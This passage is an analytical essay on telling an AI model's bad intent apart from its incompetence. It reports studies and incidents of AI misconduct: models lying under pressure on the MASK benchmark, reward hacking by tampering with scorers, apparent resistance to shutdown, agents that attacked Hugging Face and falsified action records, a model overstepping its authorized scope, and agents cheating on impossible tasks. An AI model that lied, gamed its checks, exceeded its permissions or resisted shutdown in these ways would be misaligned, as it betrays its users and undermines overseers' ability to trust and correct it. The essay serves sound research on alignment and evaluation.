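Here P is the average activation during an answer that shows the trait, N is the average during an answer to the same question that doesn't, and n is the number of pairs. Another model first rates the answers, so that only pairs with a clear contrast are used.

**Example – three numbers**

A layer of a tiny network has three numbers. They average 4, 1 and 2 when the network gives kind answers, and 1, 1 and 3 when it gives cruel ones. Subtracting the cruel averages from the kind ones gives the vector for kindness, (3, 0, −1).

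During a new answer, the layer's numbers are 2, 5 and 2. Researchers who want a kinder answer can add half the vector, which changes the numbers to 3.5, 5 and 1.5.

Changing the first number changes the network's character. The network stays as good at arithmetic as before if that skill depends only on the second number, but its competence changes too if the skill also depends on the first.

Chen and colleagues (2025) found vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up). Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that these vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's character. Adding such a vector can make a model misaligned, and subtracting it can suppress the misalignment. The strength of the effect usually depends on how much of the vector researchers add, but *PERSONA* (2026) found that some traits that conflict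 with safety training, such as self-interest, were hard to bring out even with a large amount.

Beckmann and Butlin use these results to explain emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code can hardly teach a model what an evil person would say about medicine or politics, so the model must already have been able to produce such answers, and the training made it more likely to do so. On this account, a network's different characters share one large stock of skills, and a few directions determine which skills the network uses. Motive would then be separable in much the way that Shah's plan requires.

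Some evidence supports this account. Changes to a persona vector work best in a narrow band of middle layers and do almost nothing in late ones, as one would expect if the network first selects a character and then computes an answer to match. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the same method to 240 traits and also had three models play 275 roles. Beckmann and Butlin report that between 4 and 19 directions, out of thousands possible, were enough to account for 70% of the variation between the roles. The most important direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

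But these directions don't separate motive neatly from competence. Chen and colleagues found that their three vectors shifted together during fine-tuning, and one of them was for hallucination. A model may make things up because it doesn't care about the truth or because it can't tell what it doesn't know, so a shift in that vector could reflect a change in motive or competence. Among the 275 roles, the second most important direction in two of the models had "amateur", which describes a level of skill, near one end.

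Two further results that Beckmann and Butlin cite suggest that a model's character affects more than its choice of answer. Gilg and colleagues (2026) found a direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the ordinary assistant, it was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. When the model took on an evil character, the same direction became strongly active for phishing. Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction tracking whether the model represents a claim as true also depends on the model's character. If that holds widely, engineers who change a network's motives may also change the knowledge its competence depends on.

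## Sorting the failures of language models into bad intent and incompetence

Developers have to decide why a model failed, though nobody can yet read its motives from its activations. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test that uses only what a model writes. The OpenAI researchers were studying Codex, an early model for writing computer programs, and wanted to find faults that would persist, or even get worse, as models became more capable.

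*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex, starts from the definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* but says it is unclear how to apply that definition to a model that continues text. The paper suggests that Codex is "trying" to continue a program in the style of its training data more than to help the user. If so, Codex would follow careless code with more careless code, even if it could write better code.

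### The Codex test

Suppose the user would prefer answer A and the model gives answer B. By the test, the model is misaligned if it is also

- capable of giving A, and
- capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if researchers can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, training it a little more or altering the network, as long as this draws out an ability the model already has. They also count it as capable if it can do some other task that requires the ability. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a model that meets neither may still have the ability and may still be misaligned.

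Researchers tested Codex for misalignment on 158 short programming problems. For 30 of these, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Before each new problem, they showed Codex three solved examples, either all correct or all buggy. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Since the same model wrote better code after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could have done better after the buggy ones, and that it was misaligned.

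Each part of the test can go wrong. We can safely assume that a programmer doesn't want bugs, but it is often harder to tell what the user wants, as with the grapefruit and the pills.

Capability is a matter of degree. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of a similar set of problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each. It solved one sample problem about once in 200 attempts. The test doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as capable. Extra training may teach a skill instead of revealing one, and failing to draw out a skill doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A model may also feign inability.

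The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that a little training would enable Codex to recognize the instruction to write correct code. Even if they were right, a model that can recognize an instruction when asked may not have done so while writing code. People who can find a misprint when told to look for one still miss misprints when they read. The test therefore counts many oversights as misalignment, as Google DeepMind's broad sense of "know" does.

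Chen and colleagues worried most about a different explanation, that the buggy examples might have been so unlike the training data that they left the model unable to write good code. They thought this unlikely to matter much, because the training data contained plenty of poor code and the bugs in their examples were common ones, such as off-by-one errors.

**Example – an odd layout**

A model solves 60 of 100 problems after seeing good examples and 45 after seeing buggy ones. When researchers show it examples that are correct but strangely laid out, it solves 50.

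If the layout is about as unfamiliar to the model as the bugs are, unfamiliarity explains ten of the fifteen lost problems. The model probably lost the other five by imitating the bugs, and only those five are evidence that it was doing something other than trying to help.

The original experiment had no such control. It is fairly good evidence that Codex was imitating its prompt, but "bad intent" is a strong term for the behaviour of a program that continues text.

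### Lying and being wrong

Later models can answer questions in conversation, so researchers can ask them what they believe. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used this in *The MASK Benchmark* to separate lying from being wrong. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. An inaccurate model has a false belief, which it may report honestly.

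Their benchmark has about 1,500 examples. Each one includes a prompt, such as a request for a press statement, that gives the model a reason to say something false. The researchers also ask a neutral question about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the fact and don't count its statement as a lie.

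One of their facts is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%. With invented answers, the scoring works like this:

| Answers to the neutral question | Answer under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 11.4% | Honest and accurate |
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 4% | Lie |
| 4%, 4%, 4% | 4% | Honest but inaccurate |
| 4%, 11%, 20% | 4% | No belief, so not a lie |
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | Avoids giving a figure | Evasion, so not a lie |

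Ren and colleagues tested 30 models current in early 2025. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. None of the leading models they reported on in detail was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 87.3%) but less honest (−59.9%).

The second correlation may overstate the problem. Suppose two models both lie half the time when they have a consistent belief. If the smaller model has one in 60% of the examples and the larger in 90%, their measured rates of lying will be 30% and 45%. Larger models did give consistent answers more often, so some of their extra lies may be due to having consistent beliefs more often rather than to being less honest.

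The researchers used another language model to judge the answers, and its judgments matched human labels in 86.4% of 150 cases. This is accurate enough to separate Grok 2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not to rank Claude 3.7 Sonnet against Llama 3.1 405B, which lied 28.0% of the time.

Two further results suggest that these falsehoods come from models' aims rather than from what they know. The researchers asked models to choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that placed more value on the honest outcomes lied less on the benchmark. The researchers also followed up GPT-4o's answers with a question that removed the pressure to lie, and its account of whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time.

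So MASK rules out ignorance fairly well. It is much less clear that the lies show a bad motive towards the operator, because the operator often wants them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark's six kinds of pressure. In one, the system prompt gives the model private facts and encourages it to tell the user a false story. In another, someone asks for disinformation. A model that complies does what the person instructing it wants, and wrongs whoever believes the result. But a model that invents statistics for a user who thinks they are real wrongs its own user. A developer would need to separate these cases before using a lie rate to judge intent alignment.

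### Confident guesses

A model can also state a falsehood confidently without believing otherwise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, traces this partly to how developers score answers. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing.

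The remedy they propose is to penalize wrong answers and tell the model the penalty in advance. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a model with confidence p should answer only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6, so it should say that it doesn't know.

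Not knowing the answer is a lack of competence. Presenting a guess as a fact is harder to classify, but the same scoring rule suggests a way to do it. If researchers announce the penalty for wrong answers and the model then withholds the answers it would have got wrong while still giving the right ones, it could already distinguish guesses from knowledge. It had been presenting guesses as facts because that scored well, which counts as misalignment under the Codex test. If it withholds right and wrong answers alike, it can't tell them apart, and the failure is one of competence.

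Without such an experiment, it is safer to attribute most confident errors to incompetence. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not clearly better than older ones at identifying their own wrong answers on GAIA, and a model can't deliberately conceal an error it can't detect.

### Cheating on a task

Reward hacking is usually clearer evidence of motive. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that tampered with the code that scored them instead of doing the task. METR asked one of them, OpenAI's o3, ten times whether this behaviour had followed the user's intentions, and its answer was no every time.

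This bears directly on the part of the Codex test that Chen and colleagues had to assume. A model that can say afterwards that the user didn't want the hack can tell what the user wanted. But it may not have considered this at the time, and a question that implies wrongdoing can lead a model that did nothing wrong to confess.

**Example – asking the innocent**

Researchers ask a model about ten runs in which it cheated, and it says each time that it went against the user's wishes. They then ask about ten honest runs.

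If the model makes the same confession about only one honest run, its answers distinguish the two groups well. If it does so about nine, it has merely learned to confess regardless of what it did, and its ten confessions are almost no evidence of dishonesty.

MASK includes a comparison like this, because its 83.6% figure covers both honest and dishonest answers. With a control, a confession would let us classify cheating as a failure of motive, in the sense that the model gave too much weight to its score, but it wouldn't show that the model wished the user harm.

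### Apparent resistance to shutdown

Some failures that look like bad intent are largely misunderstandings. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models disabled the shutdown command and carried on. One explanation was that they were acting to keep themselves running. Another was that they had two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and misjudged which mattered more.

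In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test and told the models explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if it left problems unsolved. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini then stopped interfering with the shutdown.

The clarification would have removed a model's reason to resist if it was mistaken about priorities, but not if it wanted to preserve itself, since it would still have been switched off. The result therefore favours an honest mistake as the explanation for these models in this test. It isn't conclusive, because a clear order also makes disobedience more conspicuous, and a model that cares about getting caught may obey for that reason.

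Changing the instructions showed what the model's behaviour depended on. Asking the model to explain itself would have been a weaker test, since either kind of model might say "I was trying to finish the problems."

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents sent one another. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research.

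The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and was told that any other method would fail. An estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released publicly.

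Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. Stealing solutions seems to have mattered less. The table gives the reasons 100 agents expressed when they joined during the busiest hour, and most expressed more than one.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
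| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A further estimate is that the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and that solutions or other agents' records were the main reason for about 30. An AI system did the sorting, and the researchers had no time to check it in detail.

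The agents had also made a factual mistake. Early on, they had worked out the answers they needed to submit, but they believed that OpenAI would check how they had got them. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have passed without attacking Hugging Face. This failure of competence helped to cause the attack, but if it had been corrected, the agents would still have cheated, only less noticeably.

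By the Codex test, the agents were misaligned. OpenAI wanted them to use the specified flaw or fail. They were able to stay out of the attack, and one agent did so after recognizing it as malicious. They could also tell what OpenAI wanted. In a sample of between 10 and 30 transcripts, the researchers found that agents often acknowledged breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The researchers saw no case where an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. The misalignment is therefore much clearer here than in Anthropic's evaluation incidents, where the prompt had told the models that everything was simulated.

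The agents also never alerted a human who could have corrected them, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. In one such case, an agent asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, and another agent vetoed this as manipulation. But many agents that had doubts about the attack itself continued. One gave its reasons as "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

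### Which motive it was

It is harder to say what the agents wanted instead. Three explanations fit parts of the evidence:

- **They wanted a passing score.** This fits their interest in the scorer and their efforts to make the record of their actions look legitimate. It doesn't easily explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing in order to help others.
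- **They wanted to serve the group.** Agents shared discoveries freely, followed assignments and wrote about helping their "peers". But only 21 of the 100 agents expressed this as a reason for joining the attack.
- **They were too persistent.** Their training may have taught them to keep looking for a way round any obstacle. Many had no clear idea of how the attack would help and simply hoped to find something useful.

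Even if the explanation about the group is right, the agents may have made an honest mistake. One researcher noted that they had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have taken messages from other agents as instructions. If so, they were partly mistaken about whose wishes they should follow. But one agent reasoned that its task instructions didn't include helping the others and that the arrangement was risky. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, because they had agreed with OpenAI to leave that question out.

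OpenAI said that the models' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups its lessons for alignment partly under reward hacking and partly under persistence, which it calls valuable but able to amplify misalignment. Developers want persistence because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use. The fault is hard to assign partly because persistence counts as competence when the obstacle is a broken tool but as a fault of motive when it is a rule.

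*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* makes a similar point about training that rewards models for completing tasks. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates between 8% and 14%. The tendency to cheat is therefore not limited to one research model, although trying to cheat on a test is much less serious than attacking a company.

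*The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay published before the outside investigation, lists some mitigating factors. A hacking test naturally suggests hacking, and OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards. These factors may have made the attack more likely, but they aren't good evidence that the agents misunderstood their assignment, since the agents wrote that the attack was outside it.

### Tests that could settle more

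On 3 August 2026, the forum post *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposed experiments on the model behind the attack. One of its questions is whether the model would sabotage OpenAI's safety research. The table shows four others, and the last column adds a difficulty with each experiment.

| Question | Proposed experiment | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
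| Does the model know that OpenAI objects? | Tell it that researchers will watch it closely, and see whether it misbehaves less | It may learn from the warning what they want |
| How far would it go to succeed? | Put it in charge of beds at a simulated hospital, with an occupancy rate to maintain | It may realize that no patients are at risk |
| Does it care about legal consequences? | Train it on invented documents about a law under which hacking could lead to its deletion | It may not believe the documents |
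| Is it driven by reward? | Make it believe that graders reward one action while another will get it deployed | The training may change its motives as well as its beliefs |

The last two experiments depend on implanting a belief without changing anything else, which can fail. When Jose and Stastny tried to improve a model's view of cheating, the documents they used also made the model learn to cheat faster.

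The simplest test of motive is to warn the model that researchers are monitoring it. If it then behaves better, it probably knew that they would object to its earlier behaviour. Unchanged behaviour is uninformative, because the model may not have known or may not have cared. Researchers could learn more by comparing the effect of the warning with the effect of plainly stating what they want.

**Example – two notices**

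Models M and N both go outside their assigned target in 40% of runs. Researchers give each model a notice stating either that the other systems are real and off limits or only that someone will review the run.

| | No notice | "Off limits" | "Someone will review this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **M** | 40% | 3% | 36% |
| **N** | 40% | 37% | 4% |

M seems to have misunderstood its assignment, because it stops once it learns the limits. N already knew enough to stop, but does so only when it might get caught.

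The shutdown study resembles the "off limits" column, and its models behaved like M. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had already acknowledged the limits, so they would probably behave more like N, or respond to neither notice.

OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and closed it to its own researchers. This is a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked a company, but it puts the best evidence about the model's motives out of researchers' reach. GPT-5.6 Sol is still available, but it accounted for only about one attacker in 20. Nobody outside OpenAI has established whether the research model would do something worse in other circumstances.

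### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI soon faced a similar question about a model it meant to sell. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope.

A model may take a forbidden action because it misjudges what its instructions allow, or because it understands them but gives them too little weight. To distinguish these causes, researchers could show the model a list of possible actions, with no task to complete, and ask which ones it has permission to take. If it sorts 98% of them correctly but takes forbidden actions in 15% of real tasks, ignorance of the rules can't explain most of its violations. If it sorts only 80% correctly, better instructions or training on permissions might remove much of the problem.

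As with the Codex test, success on the list wouldn't prove that the model had applied the same knowledge in the middle of a long task. Researchers could check this by interrupting the model just before it oversteps and asking whether the next action is within its permission. OpenAI needs to know why the model oversteps to choose a remedy, but it didn't need to know this to delay the release, since customers need a model that stays within its limits whatever the reason for its failures.

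### Stated reasoning as evidence

Much of the case against the Hugging Face agents comes from what they wrote while reasoning. The strength of such evidence depends on whether it counts for or against the agent that wrote it.

**Example – an admission and an excuse**

An observer thinks it equally likely that an agent broke a rule knowingly or by honest mistake.

Suppose 60% of agents that knowingly break a rule first write "this is not allowed", compared with 2% of those that break it by honest mistake. If an observer initially thinks the two cases are equally likely, reading those words should make them about 97% sure that the agent knew it was breaking the rule.

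Suppose instead that the agent writes "this must be part of the exercise". Perhaps 50% of honestly mistaken agents and 25% of agents looking for an excuse write this. The observer should then be only 67% sure that the mistake was honest.

An admission is strong evidence of bad intent because an honestly mistaken agent has little reason to make one. Excuses are weak evidence of an honest mistake, since an agent with bad intent would also find them useful. The reasoning of the Hugging Face agents is therefore more informative than that of Claude Mythos 5, which had persuaded itself that its target was simulated.

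Finding no bad motive in a model's reasoning proves even less about its intent. An AI system that searched the transcripts found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. Yet some agents gave harmful material bland, misleading descriptions when they submitted it to Hugging Face. This was deceptive whether they meant to mislead people or only automated checks, and they seldom described it that way in their reasoning.

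The agents may have been unusually candid. They tried hard to change the record of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it, but they showed no interest in changing the record of their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' reasoning. If developers started to punish models for what they write in their reasoning, the models might learn to misbehave without admitting it there.

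The record of actions was not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently always as small tests. Observers who rely on an agent's stated reasoning usually check it against what the agent did, which is harder if the agent can alter the record.

Other problems come from using a model to read the transcripts. They were so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. When the researchers asked for a second review, another copy suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents. The researchers noticed no outright lies but weren't confident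 they would have detected them.

A model's explanations are therefore weaker evidence of its motive than experiments that change what it knows, what it stands to gain or who is watching, but they help researchers choose which experiment to run. For example, many agents wrote that they were cheating because their task was impossible. A developer can test this by giving the same model a difficult task that it can solve within the rules. If the model still looks for the scorer, it was not cheating because the earlier tasks were impossible.

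## Whether building a safe successor is only a matter of competence

AI companies already use their models to help develop the next ones, as Anthropic noted in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). In time, AI systems may do most of the work of designing and training their successors. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* lists building an unaligned successor as an honest mistake, and Shah used it to illustrate how a well-meaning system could still cause human extinction.

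Mistakenly building an unaligned successor is different from buying the wrong fruit because it puts another system in charge. After buying the wrong fruit, A still wants to please H and can go back for oranges. An unaligned successor may not want to correct the mistake, and it may be more capable than A or anyone else who tries to stop it.

Even so, there is a reasonable argument that the problem is only one of competence:

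1. A system that is trying to do what H wants will want its successor to do the same.
2. It knows how much harm an unaligned successor could do.
3. If it isn't sure that its successor is aligned, it will wait or ask H.
4. It will therefore build an unaligned successor only by honest mistake, and greater skill will make such mistakes rarer.

A system that aims *de dicto* at whatever H wants will probably want an aligned successor, because H presumably wants one. Other helpers are less reliable. A system with its own copy of H's values may prefer a successor that shares that copy, including any mistakes in it. A hired system may lose its wages when its successor replaces it. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2025 that developers keep records of what AI systems do, so that wiser successors can reward them later. If a hired system believed this offer, it would have some reason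 to build a successor that keeps promises.

The danger is easy to understand, and any system able to build a successor should know about it. The claim that A will wait or ask is weaker, because A, like the planner in charge of the grain, may underestimate its own chance of error and go ahead. Asking also helps only if H knows the answer. H knows whether they like oranges, but may have no idea whether a new AI system will still be obedient once it is powerful.

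### Ten handovers

Greater skill makes mistakes rarer, but a long chain of successors needs them to be very rare. Suppose each system builds an aligned successor with probability p, and an unaligned system never does. The chance that n handovers in a row succeed is

P = pⁿ

If p is 0.95, the chance that every handover succeeds is about 0.77 for five handovers, 0.60 for ten and 0.36 for twenty. For a 90% chance that all ten succeed, each handover would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

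Developers can't rely on testing a successor and trying again if it fails. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that nobody can safely check whether an AI system would refuse a real opportunity to seize control, because checking means giving it the opportunity. Developers have to infer its behaviour from safer tests. He adds that each later jump in capability brings the same problem. People sometimes get difficult engineering right on the first attempt that matters, as with the moon landing, but developers would have to do so repeatedly.

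The calculation also assumes that every handover is equally risky, which is unlikely. As Carlsmith notes, an early success is evidence that the method works, and the system it produces can help with the next attempt. But each successor may be harder to understand than the last. The table shows how much changes in risk between handovers matter, starting from a 5% chance of failure.

| Chance of failure at each handover | Chance that all ten succeed |
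|---|---|
| Halves each time | 90% |
| Stays at 5% | 60% |
| Grows by a fifth each time | 24% |

### Errors that shrink or grow

So far a handover has either succeeded or failed, but a successor could also be slightly wrong. Let e be the error in a system's motives, where 0 means that it cares about exactly what it should. Each system passes on a fraction r of its own error and adds 0.01 of new error:

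e in the successor = r × e + 0.01

The first system in the chain has no error.

| r | Error after 20 generations | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | Settles at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | Settles at 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | Keeps growing |
| 1.1 | 0.57 | Keeps growing faster |

When r is below 1, the error settles at 0.01/(1 − r). Christiano's claim that good motives form a basin of attraction amounts to saying that r is below 1 for systems whose motives are nearly right. Suppose A gives H's losses slightly too little weight. If A mostly wants to help, it may notice that H keeps complaining, work out why, and train its successor to care more, so that the successor inherits only part of the error. If A instead uses its own judgement to grade the successor's training, the successor may learn to exploit whatever A undervalues, and the error may grow.

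Clymer compares the same idea to a ball in a bowl. A small change in circumstances nudges the ball, and it rolls back as the AI systems find and repair the damage, but a large enough change sends it over the rim. He says he doesn't know whether real systems behave like this, but argues that AI systems doing the research could investigate the question at least as well as the humans they replaced.

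The bowl could fail in several ways even if r is 0.5 for small errors. For example, r might rise to 1.1 once the error is above 0.1. A chain that had settled at an error of 0.02 would be safe from ordinary mistakes, but one bad handover that added 0.15 instead of 0.01 would raise the error to 0.16. The error would then pass 0.5 within nine more generations, even if every later system worked as carefully as before.

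The new errors could also get larger. If r stays at 0.5 but the new error doubles with each generation, the total error reaches 0.43 after six generations. This might happen if AI systems improved at building AI faster than at aligning it, because each successor would be a bigger change from the system that had to align it. The basin of attraction therefore protects a chain only if the steps between generations are small enough for correction to keep up with the new errors.

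A third difficulty is that many copies of one model may go wrong together. Clymer gives the example of a philosophical argument that persuades one copy to change its values and then spreads to the rest. Human overseers might notice and stop it, because an argument that persuades the model may not persuade them. He therefore thinks AI systems should replace human overseers only if AI systems' failures resemble one another no more than they resemble human failures. A company that runs thousands of copies of its best model would find this condition hard to meet.

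### Motives that resist correction

Some small errors also matter more than others. Suppose systems P and Q are both slightly and equally wrong about which fruit H likes, but P wants to be corrected, while Q sees any change to its goals as damage. P will ask H to check its plans for a successor. Q may take care to build a successor that keeps Q's goals, and the more skilled Q is, the better it will preserve the error. Greater competence therefore lowers r for P but may raise it for Q.

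One reply is to avoid building systems like Q. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, accepts that slightly wrong goals could be disastrous in a system that tries as hard as possible to shape the distant future. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely. Such a system's motives can be quite strange, provided it refuses the dangerous options it actually meets. He compares such a system to an image classifier that makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use.

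This makes a small error in motive less alarming, but building a successor is an especially difficult test for it. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system with some long-term goals might look for a way to achieve them that its scruples don't forbid. Building a successor could be one such way. A system that would never itself disobey H might still build a successor that lacks this scruple, perhaps without regarding that as disobedience.

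### Research that is hard to check

If alignment research were easy to check, humans could catch many of A's mistakes before a successor was in use. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people check it:

- Sometimes they only have to see whether a number has improved, such as a model's score at predicting text.
- In ordinary science, they can use experiments and mathematics.
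- In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue.

Work on making AI more capable mostly belongs to the first two groups. Much alignment research is ordinary science too, but some of it is conceptual, including the final judgement that a new system is safe to use. A developer can try again when a training run fails to make a model more capable, but mistakenly judging a dangerous system to be safe may leave no one able to try again.

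Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute apply this to a chain of successors in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). In their model, Agent N and human researchers study how to align Agent N+1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer puts Agent N+1 to work, and it helps assess Agent N+2. Each agent must therefore be both safe and good enough at research for people to trust its assessment of the next one.

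Bowkis and colleagues worry about research that is convincing but wrong. They deliberately set aside sabotage by the agents, and they also set aside research that everyone knows has failed, since a developer could then decide not to go ahead. When the research is convincing but wrong, A has no doubts about it, so its willingness to wait or ask when unsure offers no protection.

Training an agent on human reviews can make this more likely.

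**Example – fewer errors, worse reviews**

A's research contains 100 errors. Reviewers catch 90% of the 50 obvious ones and 10% of the 50 subtle ones, so they catch 50 in all.

The developer trains A on the reviews, which removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them. Five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain, and reviewers now catch only nine of these 50. They may think that errors have fallen by 82%, when the true drop is 50%.

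An agent may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would never think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Even if every study is sound, someone still has to combine them.

**Example – ten reassuring papers**

H thinks there is a 20% chance that the successor is scheming. A then writes ten papers, each using a test that detects a scheming successor half the time and never flags one that isn't scheming. None of the tests detects scheming.

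If the tests are independent, a scheming successor would pass all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. H should now put the chance of scheming at about 0.02%.

But suppose all ten tests rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong and none of the tests work. A scheming successor would then pass all ten about 10% of the time. The chance that a successor that passes them all is scheming would be about 2.5%, a hundred times higher than if the tests failed independently, and an eleventh paper based on the same theory would hardly reduce it.

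Most of these are failures of competence, but not all. An agent that has learned to write whatever reviewers approve may be trying to win approval more than to find the truth, which is a fault of motive. Such an agent need not be scheming as Bowkis and colleagues define it, because it can cheat on its tasks without having a hidden long-term plan. They cite figures from the models' developers showing that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples. The systems available for this research may therefore not be well-meaning enough for the argument to apply.

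### Replies from those who would hand over the work

Carlsmith's main reply is that humans only need to build an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. This should be no harder than aligning a superintelligent system themselves, and is probably much easier. They could start with research they can check by experiment, then use large amounts of it to improve their methods for checking the rest.

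For example, a developer could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, and physicists from other fields could then try to reproduce them with the model's help. If they succeeded, the method they used to check the model's work might also help people judge alignment research that they couldn't check alone. Researchers could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a method helped people find them.

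Bowkis and colleagues recommend similar experiments, so the two sides largely agree on what to do next. They disagree more about how far the results would generalise. A method that works in string theory could still fail on the ten papers. Many of the existing methods break a large question into smaller ones that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the smaller questions still need difficult judgements, and that these methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are related.

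Carlsmith also explains why good motives help with this problem. People who check work usually rely partly on what they know about whoever produced it. A manager may be able to catch an employee's innocent bugs but not bugs the employee has hidden on purpose. That is enough if the manager has good reason to trust the employee. Solving motivation first would therefore make A's remaining errors easier to catch, though the subtle errors in the example would survive even if A were perfectly sincere.

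Clymer instead compares handing safety work to AI with leaving it to humans, who also make mistakes and may leak secrets. He argues that handing it over is safer if the AI systems are more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task, and at least as trustworthy. He expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish than capability. He thinks human oversight may become a formality anyway. If AI systems complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, a person who approves the results has little idea what they are approving.

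Clymer's comparison is a sensible way to choose between two options, but both may be dangerous. If humans would succeed at each handover 90% of the time and AI systems 95%, a developer should choose the AI systems but would still have a 40% chance of failure over ten handovers. Clymer says that his comparison doesn't measure the total risk.

### Whether anyone can wait

The argument that A will wait if it is unsure assumes that waiting is safe and that H allows it.

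**Example – the rival**

A can deploy its successor now, with a 5% chance that it is unaligned. Another year of research would reduce that chance to 2.5%. But there is a 10% chance that a less careful company will release its own system during that year, and that system would have a 30% chance of being unaligned.

If A waits, the total risk is 0.9 × 2.5% + 0.1 × 30% = 5.25%, which is slightly higher than if A goes ahead. If both companies agreed to wait for the year, the risk would be 2.5%.

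A may have good motives, make the best available choice by going ahead, and still build an unaligned successor. More skill at alignment would help, but so would an agreement between the companies, which A may be unable to arrange. H can also cause this outcome by ordering A to go ahead for profit despite knowing the risk, since A may obey, as it did when H wanted the sister's savings.

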